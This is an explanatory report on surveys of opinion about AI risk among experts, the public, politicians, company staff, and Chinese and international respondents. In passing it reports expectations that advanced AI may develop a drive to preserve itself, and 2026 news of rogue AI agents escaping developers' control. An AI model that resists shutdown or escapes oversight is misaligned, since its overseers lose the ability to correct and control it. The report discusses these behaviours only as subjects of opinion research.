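- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. They wanted to go slower.

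The disagreement arises because well-informed people can make opposite predictions about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. They can still agree that the subject deserves attention. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought those risks were generally overstated. Field inferred the clusters from correlations in a small sample, so they are better understood as tendencies than as two camps that include every expert.

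The same person can also feel both hope and fear about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who classed 41% of the scientists as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits. The share among the public was 21%. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have reason to expect greater benefits and greater harms than people who regard it as ordinary software.

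### Why experts and the public differ

In Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that people have nuanced views on AI that don't depend on technical knowledge. The researcher criticizes the "deficit model", the view held by many researchers that the public worries because it knows too little.

Most of the evidence supports the critics. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Among experts, Field found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Field also found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Concern could lead to knowledge rather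 than the reverse, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Either way, these results don't fit a simple rule that knowledge calms people. Knowledge may still explain narrower disagreements, such as the one over truck drivers.

Self-interest is a better supported explanation for the differences between experts and the public, particularly on trust in companies. Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts in private business. O’Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worried too much. In Loakman and Lin's small sample, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought that developers should be free to train models on copyrighted work without permission. Loakman and Lin point out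 that practitioners stand to gain from looser rules.

But company pay cannot explain all of the optimism. More than three-quarters of the researchers in the University College London survey worked in universities or research organizations, yet only 9% thought that the risks were greater than the benefits, though academics do benefit from interest in AI through grants and careers. Some self-interested answers are also accurate. The 76% of experts who say that AI will benefit them personally are probably right, since most of the experts make a living from it.

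The size of the gap between experts and the public depends heavily on who is surveyed. Response rates among experts were low, at about 8% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 10% for Field, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. How a survey defines an expert also matters. Loakman and Lin found that 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public saw AI's present effect on society as negative, and their practitioners were far more negative than those in any of the larger surveys. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, handle this better by treating economists, AI company employees and policy researchers as separate groups.

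Selection probably does not explain the gap, though. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the United States. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%. Even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

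Different time horizons may explain part of the disagreement over extinction. Brauner and colleagues asked about the next ten years, while AI Impacts set no date. An expert could rate extinction by the early 2030s as almost impossible and still give it a 5% chance eventually. Members of the public may pay less attention to the date and respond to the general idea. Time horizons can't explain the rest of the gap. The public expects powerful AI later than experts do, so if worry came from expecting it soon, the public would be less worried than experts.

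### Results that predate the models of 2026

Most of these comparisons describe opinion about much weaker AI systems than those now in use. The German survey dates from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out (Petrova 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*).

| Survey | When people answered | Whose views |
|---|---|---|
| Brauner and colleagues | Early 2023 | Experts and the public |
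| YouGov on the extinction statement | July 2023 | Public |
| AI Impacts | Fall 2023 | Experts |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | Students |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Experts, set beside a 2023 survey of the public |
| Pew Research Center | August–October 2024 | Experts and the public |
| Loakman and Lin | 2025 | Experts and a convenience sample of the public |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Experts |
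| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | Audience at a book event |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public |

Field's survey appeared in 2025, so it also predates the 2026 models. The age of the data matters more for experts, who have been revising their expectations, than for the public, whose concern in Pew's polls has been steady since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute asked many of the same people its question about AI's importance in 2040 twice, nine months apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends this kind of repetition to tell real changes of mind from noise. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between them widened slightly.

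Although the experts in that panel expected more from AI, they were not pessimistic in May 2026, when a majority still predicted a positive effect on the country. But they and every other expert in the table answered before the news about rogue AI agents that September.

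## Politicians, officials and company leaders in democracies

The most detailed survey of people in power covered local elected officials in the United States, who have little say over AI. Hatz and colleagues asked the same questions about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about six months after. Their results are the best early baseline for officials' opinions.

### Local American officials before and after ChatGPT

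CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys state and local officials, ran both waves. It drew random samples from its list of officials with public contact details, limited to those serving places with more than 1,000 residents. The first wave ran from April 1 to May 29, 2022, and the second, with a new sample, from May 9 to June 20, 2023. Among respondents who gave their personal details, 57% were Republicans, 72% were men and the median age was in the mid-sixties. The article does not include a response rate. The places in the sample were slightly larger, better educated and more Democratic than the typical American locality.

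Most officials expected AI to do social and political damage between 2025 and 2050. Besides more surveillance and misinformation, 64% expected weaker data security, 59% more political polarization, 56% a higher probability of war between great powers, and 53% a weaker American democracy. Many also expected benefits, including more innovation (62%) and better local transportation and infrastructure (51%). About a quarter answered "I don't know" to questions about war and international conflict, and 54% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

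Officials supported many specific proposals, including stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers at risk from automation (76%), and rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%). A universal basic income was the only proposal that most of them opposed (58%).

Support for regulation in general rose sharply between the waves.

| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
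|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise of 18 points is too large to be explained by chance, which would rarely move the figure by more than about six points. Whether the rise was larger among Republicans is less certain, because the difference between the parties' changes was not statistically significant in the researchers' regression. Officials' expectations of harm hardly changed between the waves, so ChatGPT probably made a problem they already believed in seem urgent, rather than convincing them that AI was more dangerous.

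The survey had no questions about loss of control or extinction, and neither did the previous one. In that earlier survey, conducted in October 2020 for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials which uses of AI they approved of.

### Legislators and their staff

State legislators have more power over AI than township officials, but few answer surveys. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and heard back from 129 offices, about 2%. Of these, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately. Given a choice between two statements, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said the risks would not be too hard to address. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) were close on this question.

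The parties differed much more over remedies. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern in state legislative votes. In 2019, Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature unanimously passed a bill requiring that software used to assess defendants before trial be open to public inspection, but only after the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. In 2021, a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

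Evidence on members of Congress comes mostly from their public statements. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for each member's statements and another to score them. Few members had publicly taken artificial general intelligence seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in either party. A reporter at NOTUS, a Washington news site, built a database of members' statements and bills and found a strong partisan split, with Democrats generally wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly favoring a hands-off approach. The two results are compatible because the NOTUS database mainly covered views on regulation, while the scores measured beliefs about how powerful AI will become. Neither method can distinguish a member who doubts the danger from one who has never mentioned it.

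Attention to AI risk in Washington grew quickly during 2026. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the worries of people in the industry hardly registered in the White House or Congress. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that by September, lawmakers of both parties were proposing bills amid concern that developers were losing control of frontier models. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) describes one bipartisan proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, which would set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI.

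Two 2026 surveys of people in Washington had headline results about AI regulation and use rather than danger. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported that 57% of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) covered a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff about their own habits, in which 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier.

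In a YouGov survey of British members of Parliament for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* describes a later survey of just over 100 members, in which 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

Some British politicians have gone much further. More than 100 lawmakers, including a former minister for AI and a former defense secretary, have backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for rules on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to California Insider. But they were drawn from well over 1,500 members of both houses of Parliament and three devolved legislatures, and ControlAI asked for their support. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most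 pressing issue facing humanity and thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare the speech (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Ministers have been more measured. That month Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, said in a written answer that the government was optimistic about AI, but that advanced AI could lead to serious security risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

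For the European Union, votes are better evidence than surveys. In 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act, which Hatz and colleagues call the world's most comprehensive law on AI. The vote shows that a majority was willing to impose binding rules, but not which risks they had in mind. The Act covers everyday uses of AI as well as the most capable models, so a member who worried only about unfair hiring software had reason to vote for it.

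### What foreign policy experts expect

Any agreement between governments on frontier AI would also depend on foreign policy advisers, many of whom expect little from it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed more than 350 people around the world with knowledge of AI, security, governance, civil society or law for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026. Respondents made two predictions about 2035 on sliders from 0 to 100.

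Respondents used one slider to rate how coherent AI governance would be. More than 80% chose a score below 50, and 52% chose one below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29.

The other forecast was about how widely the ability to build frontier AI would spread, and it split respondents into two groups. 46% predicted that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models, as a result of continued concentration, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10% gave an answer between 40 and 60. A deal between Washington and Beijing could cover most of the danger if the ability stays concentrated, but much less of it if the ability spreads.

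The Council then asked what might change these predictions. More than 70% thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% said the same of a serious AI accident. A binding treaty would make governance more coherent almost by definition, so the low scores for 2035 suggest that most respondents don't expect one within a decade. Only 44% thought protests against AI would make governance more coherent, and 35% expected protests to have minimal effect.

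These are forecasts, and a respondent who doubts that a treaty will happen may still strongly want one. But officials who expect talks to fail have less reason to spend time and political capital on them.

### Company leaders and their staff

People working on the strongest models became more openly worried during 2026. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training stronger models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal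 does not make it safe.

The report draws on more than two dozen sources at companies that employ thousands of people. That is enough to establish that the debate is real, but not what share of employees hold each view, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Most of these employees are also AI experts in the sense used so far. They matter here because their leaders need them and some have acted on their views. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". An earlier story in Fortune (2026) included the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but that is one person's impression.

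Company leaders have given mixed signals. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over possible critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month, Anthropic, which had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public, said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

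Executives have commercial reasons both to warn and to reassure. A warning advertises a product's power and can build support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Reassurance helps sell the product and the company's shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound and governments that their models are not too dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both companies have warned of danger and then released bigger models.

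The warnings could still be sincere despite that record. An executive who truly fears AI but expects less careful competitors to press ahead would also warn and keep building. Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than words. Coxon gave up a job, and OpenAI gave something up by slowing Astra, although by September 1 the company was promising a broad release soon.

The leading AI companies have also made voluntary commitments together, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company can accept auditors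 more easily when its main rivals must pay for them too. The accord's voluntary promises still fall short of the compulsory safety standards that most Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted. Its name reveals little about the administration's fears, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

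Statements by outsiders also need careful interpretation. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. A safety researcher might sign because they think Anthropic is moving too fast, and an accelerationist because they think its warnings are hypocritical. The number of signatures doesn't show how many people signed for each reason, and nobody knows how many saw the statement and declined to sign.

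### Nearer to experts or to the public

Elites resemble AI experts most on whether AI does more good than harm. In 2023, 44% of British members of Parliament were optimistic about AI. That is somewhat nearer to the 56% of American experts who expected AI to be good for their country than to the 17% of the American public who did, though the comparison is rough because the questions and countries differ. Among local American officials, 38% expected AI to make the economy grow and 24% expected it to make the economy shrink.

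All the groups have similar views on everyday harms. The share of local officials who expected more misinformation is close to the shares of experts and the public who told Pew they were highly concerned about inaccurate information. Officials expected job losses more often than experts and less often than the public, though they answered about their own communities, and one to two years earlier.

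Elites are divided over the risk of losing control of AI. Many staff at the leading laboratories talk like the most alarmed minority of AI experts. Most politicians had said little about the subject before the summer of 2026, although large majorities of the public already wanted slower development. The September bills brought some American lawmakers closer to the public, but the bills' sponsors are a small part of Congress.

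Leaders' views on extinction are the hardest to judge, because almost all the evidence is signatures. Company leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on building stronger models, and only a minority of British lawmakers has backed ControlAI. Politicians behave most like American voters, many of whom call extinction likely but few of whom rank AI among their top issues.

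## What surveys find among the Chinese public and in other countries

In international surveys that cover both countries, people in China are about 20 to 55 percentage points more positive about AI than Americans, depending on the question. These surveys mostly ask whether people trust AI or expect it to be useful. But when Chinese pollsters ask about losing work to AI, more than half of respondents usually say they are worried, at least as large a share as in comparable American polls.

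### Trust and expected benefits

The most quoted comparison appears in the 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. The data come from online polls by Ipsos, which ask whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

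The largest study with detailed Chinese results is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The team works at the University of Melbourne, although Asterisk credits the study to the University of Queensland. The accounting firm KPMG helped fund it. The team surveyed between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country through online panels and matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region.

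The researchers gave each respondent a short definition of AI and randomly assigned them one of four topics: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. Many of the trust questions referred to that topic, so some of the Chinese respondents who said they trusted AI were thinking of software that helps doctors diagnose patients.

In a separate summary of the Chinese results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 68% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 92% accepted or approved of it. Although 67% were concerned about negative outcomes and 62% said they had come across inaccurate results from AI, only 10% believed that its risks outweighed its benefits.

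The study is also the likely source of a figure in Chinese state media. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (September 6, 2026) reported that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, citing only "a recent survey". The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* attributes the same 69% to KPMG's survey of 47 countries. If that is Xinhua's source, the answers were about 20 months old when Xinhua published the figure. The Chinese summary also gives 69% as the share who believe current safeguards are sufficient, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

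Edelman, a public relations company that runs regular surveys on trust, reported the widest gap. In November 2025 it reported that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) uses the figures as evidence of a broad difference in outlook.

| Question | China | United States | Gap in points |
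|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI (Edelman) | 87% | 32% | 55 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | over 85% | under 45% | over 40 |
| Employees willing to trust AI at work (Gillespie and colleagues) | 73% | 52% | 21 |

The gap is smallest on the most specific question, about relying on AI's output at work. Employees may be answering that question from experience, while people asked whether they "trust AI" may be expressing a general feeling about technology and progress. Three surveys are too few to establish this explanation.

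Asterisk's essay argues that broad survey questions can't distinguish enthusiasm from fear of being left behind. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and the survivors learned that people who failed to adapt could expect little help. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which every new opportunity looks like the last one. A person with that attitude might call AI beneficial in the way that learning English is, because they feel they must not miss it.

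This is a good reason not to equate high trust with an absence of worry, but it doesn't make the enthusiasm false. In the Melbourne study, 82% of Chinese respondents said they had already personally experienced or observed benefits from AI.

### Worry about jobs

Chinese workers appear to be growing more worried that AI might replace their jobs. *Why China's government worries about AI (2026)* cites a state think tank's report in which the share of workers with this worry rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

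A newer survey, published in August 2026 by the technology company Tencent and Fudan University in Shanghai, found a similar level of worry. Liu (2026), in *AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take our jobs?"), reports that 54.3% of respondents feared that AI would take their job, and 62.0% feared that people who understood AI better would replace them. Liu does not give the sample size, and Tencent sells AI products, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

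Both figures are higher than the 41% of employed Americans who told Annenberg that they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The Chinese questions were different, and the Chinese samples may include more people in cities and offices. Still, Edelman's figures suggest that American workers would be much more worried than Chinese workers, and the job surveys do not show this.

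The Tencent and Fudan study also offers some support for Asterisk's argument. Skilled AI users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of personal anxiety, but also 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. Fortune (2026) describes something similar among people who have lost work or fear losing it. Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, says that they are often eager to try businesses built on AI, and that there is far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere.

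Wei, however, reports that the share of Chinese respondents concerned about AI displacing workers fell from 60.5% to 39.44% in 2025, while the most common worry, at 45.79%, was that overusing AI would weaken people's own abilities. Wei doesn't give the question's wording. If respondents were choosing from a list of risks, some may have picked a newly popular answer instead of job loss without feeling any safer. The think tank's trend covers workers, who have more reason than retired people to think about their jobs. Two of the three sources put worry about job loss above 50%, but this evidence is too weak to show a steady rise.

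Young people seem to worry most. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in 2025 that 71.59% of its young respondents worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". Only the cost of housing and living worried more of them. The item combines employment with AI, so some respondents may have been thinking about unemployment in general, which is high among the young. Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users that September and found that the younger respondents were, the more anxious they were about their careers. Nearly 80% of those it interviewed feared that AI would devalue their professional skills.

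This undercuts Wei's claim that young Americans feel more threatened than young Chinese. Wei's American evidence is a Harvard poll in which 59% of people aged 18 to 29 said AI threatened their job prospects. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern is growing among young Americans, but Chinese people starting office careers do not seem much less worried.

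People's actions are also evidence of their opinions. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, reports that a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter in June 2024 accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers with driverless taxis. The complaint became a leading topic on Chinese social media. Since then a labor arbitrator in Beijing and a court in Hangzhou have ruled that an employer can't dismiss someone merely because AI can do the job more cheaply. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, reports that on October 23, 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about the pace of AI deployment in labor-intensive industries. Because the government wants AI to be used everywhere, its caution suggests that it doesn't think the public is simply enthusiastic.

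### Privacy and false information

Privacy is another everyday concern for Chinese respondents. Soo (2018), in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*, reports that 76.3% of 8,000 people surveyed by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. The survey took place years before ChatGPT, and its results contradicted a common belief that Chinese people don't mind giving up personal data.

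Chinese answers about false information in the Melbourne study are close to the average for all 47 countries. In China, 70% were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have made it, the same as the average. Slightly fewer people in China worried that AI was manipulating elections (58%, compared with 64% overall). That result is hard to interpret because China has no competitive national elections, so respondents may have had foreign ones in mind.

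### Loss of control

The most useful Chinese source on severe risks is a yearly survey on international security from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, uses 2,000 of the 2,162 responses collected online in July and September 2025. Researchers set quotas for gender, age, region, and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated the threat to China from each of 17 challenges, two of them about AI, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

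| Threat to China | Average rating | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 3.21 | 42% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI becoming a reality | 2.86 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |

Uncontrolled AI ranked 13th of the 17, but above nuclear war, which hardly anyone considers minor. The ratings probably combine how bad an event would be with how likely it seems, so a low score may just mean that the respondent doesn't expect the event soon. Fewer than 5% answered "not sure", so most people had some opinion about AI escaping control.

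Americans are probably more worried about this than Chinese people are, but the size of the difference is unknown. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about human survival, 43 points above the Chinese figure of 30%. But about 61% of the Chinese respondents rated uncontrolled AI as at least a medium threat, and if "medium" means roughly the same as "somewhat concerned", the gap falls to 12 points. The Chinese question was also about danger to China rather than to humanity, and people answered it a year before the September 2026 news about rogue AI agents.

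In the survey, twice as many respondents gave a high threat rating to competition with the United States as to uncontrolled AI. Someone who rates both as high threats might well accept more risk from AI to avoid losing that competition.

### Pausing and regulating AI

In 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for an AI pause, the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese research group, polled people in China about the idea. Of those who answered, 27.4% supported pausing the training of the most powerful systems, and 5.65% supported pausing all research on large models, so at most about 33% supported some kind of pause. In American polls that year, support ranged from 58% to 61%.

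About 91% of the Chinese respondents wanted mandatory safety rules for large models. In 2023, the two publics therefore disagreed much more about stopping AI than about regulating it. Both results are now dated, because they describe reactions to the first months of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

In the more recent Melbourne study, 63% of Chinese respondents said AI needed regulation, slightly below the 70% across all 47 countries. One reason could be that many think the rules are already in place, since 69% of Chinese respondents considered current safeguards sufficient, compared with 43% across the 47 countries.

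The same study asked who should regulate AI. International law was the most popular choice in most countries, with support ranging from 60% to 86%, so at least 60% of Chinese respondents must have supported it. However, the summary for China does not include international law among the forms of regulation people there expect. The forms it lists are joint regulation with industry, government oversight and an independent regulator.

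### Income, political system and trust in institutions

People in poorer democracies answer more like the Chinese than like Americans, which suggests that China's political system is not the main reason Chinese respondents are so positive about AI. The political system could still contribute. Semafor quotes Kyle Chan, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, on the official line: "AI is great, let’s go all in."

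Gillespie and colleagues divided the countries they surveyed into advanced and emerging economies, following the International Monetary Fund's classification. Most of the 17 emerging economies hold competitive elections, including Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| Accept or approve of AI | 65% | 84% | 92% |

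Trust in AI is 29 points higher in China than in the advanced economies, and acceptance is 27 points higher. Emerging economies as a group are also above the advanced economies, by 18 points on trust and 19 on acceptance. So roughly two-thirds of the gap between China and the advanced economies is common to emerging economies in general. The remaining 8 to 11 points might be due to China's political system, or to something else particular to China or to the sample. This split is only approximate, because the emerging group includes China and three other authoritarian states, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

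Other international polls from 2026 are consistent with this. GZERO Media (2026) reports that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and that the United States and Canada had the largest net share expecting AI to make society worse. For *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), Pew found that people in richer countries were more worried that AI will widen economic inequality. Roughly seven in ten adults or more in Australia, South Korea and the United States expected AI to cause job losses over 20 years. In the median country, 37% were more worried than excited and 41% were equally worried and excited.

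None of these Pew results come from mainland China. Pew used to poll there, and in Pew Research Center (2013), 53% of Chinese respondents called corrupt officials a very big problem, even though that is a risky complaint to make. Pew's own polling on the mainland appears to have stopped after 2016. The Pew study can therefore show that income matters in general, but not how China would compare on the same questions.

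Income doesn't fully explain the differences between countries, because people in some rich countries are also at ease with AI. The Fund classifies the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as emerging economies, but the Emirates have a higher income per person than much of Europe. In the Melbourne study, 91% of people in the Emirates and 88% in Saudi Arabia used AI at least every few months, compared with an average of 58% in advanced economies. Singapore, a wealthy state that one party has governed since independence, had the highest use of any advanced economy, at 73%. The political systems of all three countries could be part of the reason.

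Confidence in institutions fits these cases better than income or elections do. Between 65% and 90% of people in China, India, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest, while half or more of people in the United States did not. The high-confidence countries include a rich democracy, Norway, and a poor one, India.

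Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model of survey answers from all 47 countries to estimate how strongly different beliefs predict trust in AI when the others stay constant. The strongest predictor was a combined measure of confidence in institutions and belief that existing laws are adequate, with a weight of 0.62, followed by expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and perceived risks (−0.08). Trust was in turn the strongest predictor of whether people accepted AI. Once the model included all of these beliefs, living in an emerging economy made only a small difference to acceptance.

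The model can't show that confidence causes trust, because people who already like AI are probably more willing to believe that governments and companies will use it well. Even if confidence does matter, the political system could influence it, since a government that controls the news can raise confidence in itself or make people reluctant to admit they have none. How much this affects Chinese answers is a separate question about the surveys' reliability.

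The kind of work people do may also matter. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require them to be physically present, such as factory or delivery work, compared with 47% of Americans. Today's AI mostly threatens desk work, so a smaller share of Chinese workers have an immediate reason to fear it. This would explain both the national optimism and the anxiety among young graduates.

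Recent history gives people in China another reason for optimism. As Sheehan points out, income per person grew about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, while technology repeatedly changed how people worked. Americans have no comparable experience. But growth has slowed and wages have stagnated in recent years, so the optimism could fade if it depends on expecting a better life.

Pew's researchers offer a different explanation for the gap between rich and poor countries. People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and those who have heard more are more likely to expect job losses. China doesn't fit this explanation well, because Chinese opinion does not yet resemble American opinion even though most people there know about AI. In the survey of more than 7,000 people that Wei cites, over 96% knew about AI and more than 54% used it.

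Opinion has changed elsewhere, though. Gillespie and colleagues asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022 and again two years later. In Brazil, a democracy with an emerging economy, the share who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 71% to 44%, and the share who felt worried rose from half to 75%. Brazil's earlier figure of 71% was slightly higher than the one Xinhua published for China in September 2026.

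## Chinese students, specialists and officials on AI risk

There is no published poll of Chinese leaders on AI risk. The best substitutes are a 2024 survey of students at China's two most prestigious universities and a small ranking exercise with policy specialists. The remaining evidence comes from speeches, official documents and essays, in which people chose their words for an audience.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

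In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, about half at each, for *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). Many graduates of these universities go on to influential jobs, but students have no direct say over policy, so they are at most a future elite.

| Statement or question | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
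| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| Developers worldwide should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |

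The students were about as hopeful as the Chinese public. They ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals people did not intend) last among the likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the American research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so the students' ranking is weaker evidence of a Chinese outlook than it seems.

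Existential risk ranked higher when the students compared AI's dangers with one another. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes (27%), and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and wealth inequality. When Corvino and Li also counted lower choices, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation. A student can think AI less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still regard extinction as one of the worst things AI might do.

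The students were more worried than American adults about AI's effects on their daily lives. About 49% were largely unworried, compared with 72% of the Americans, who had answered the same question for Rethink Priorities a year earlier.

Although 61% of students disagreed that AI will be safe without cooperation between the two governments, this doesn't show that most wanted a treaty. Some may have disagreed because they thought AI would be unsafe whatever governments did. Only about a quarter were confident that AI would be safe without cooperation.

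American polls from late 2022 and 2023 also found majority support for government regulation, from 55% to 82% depending on the wording. Corvino and Li acknowledge that their questions on regulation and cooperation were political, that the majority answers matched government policy, and that fear of repercussions may have influenced some respondents.

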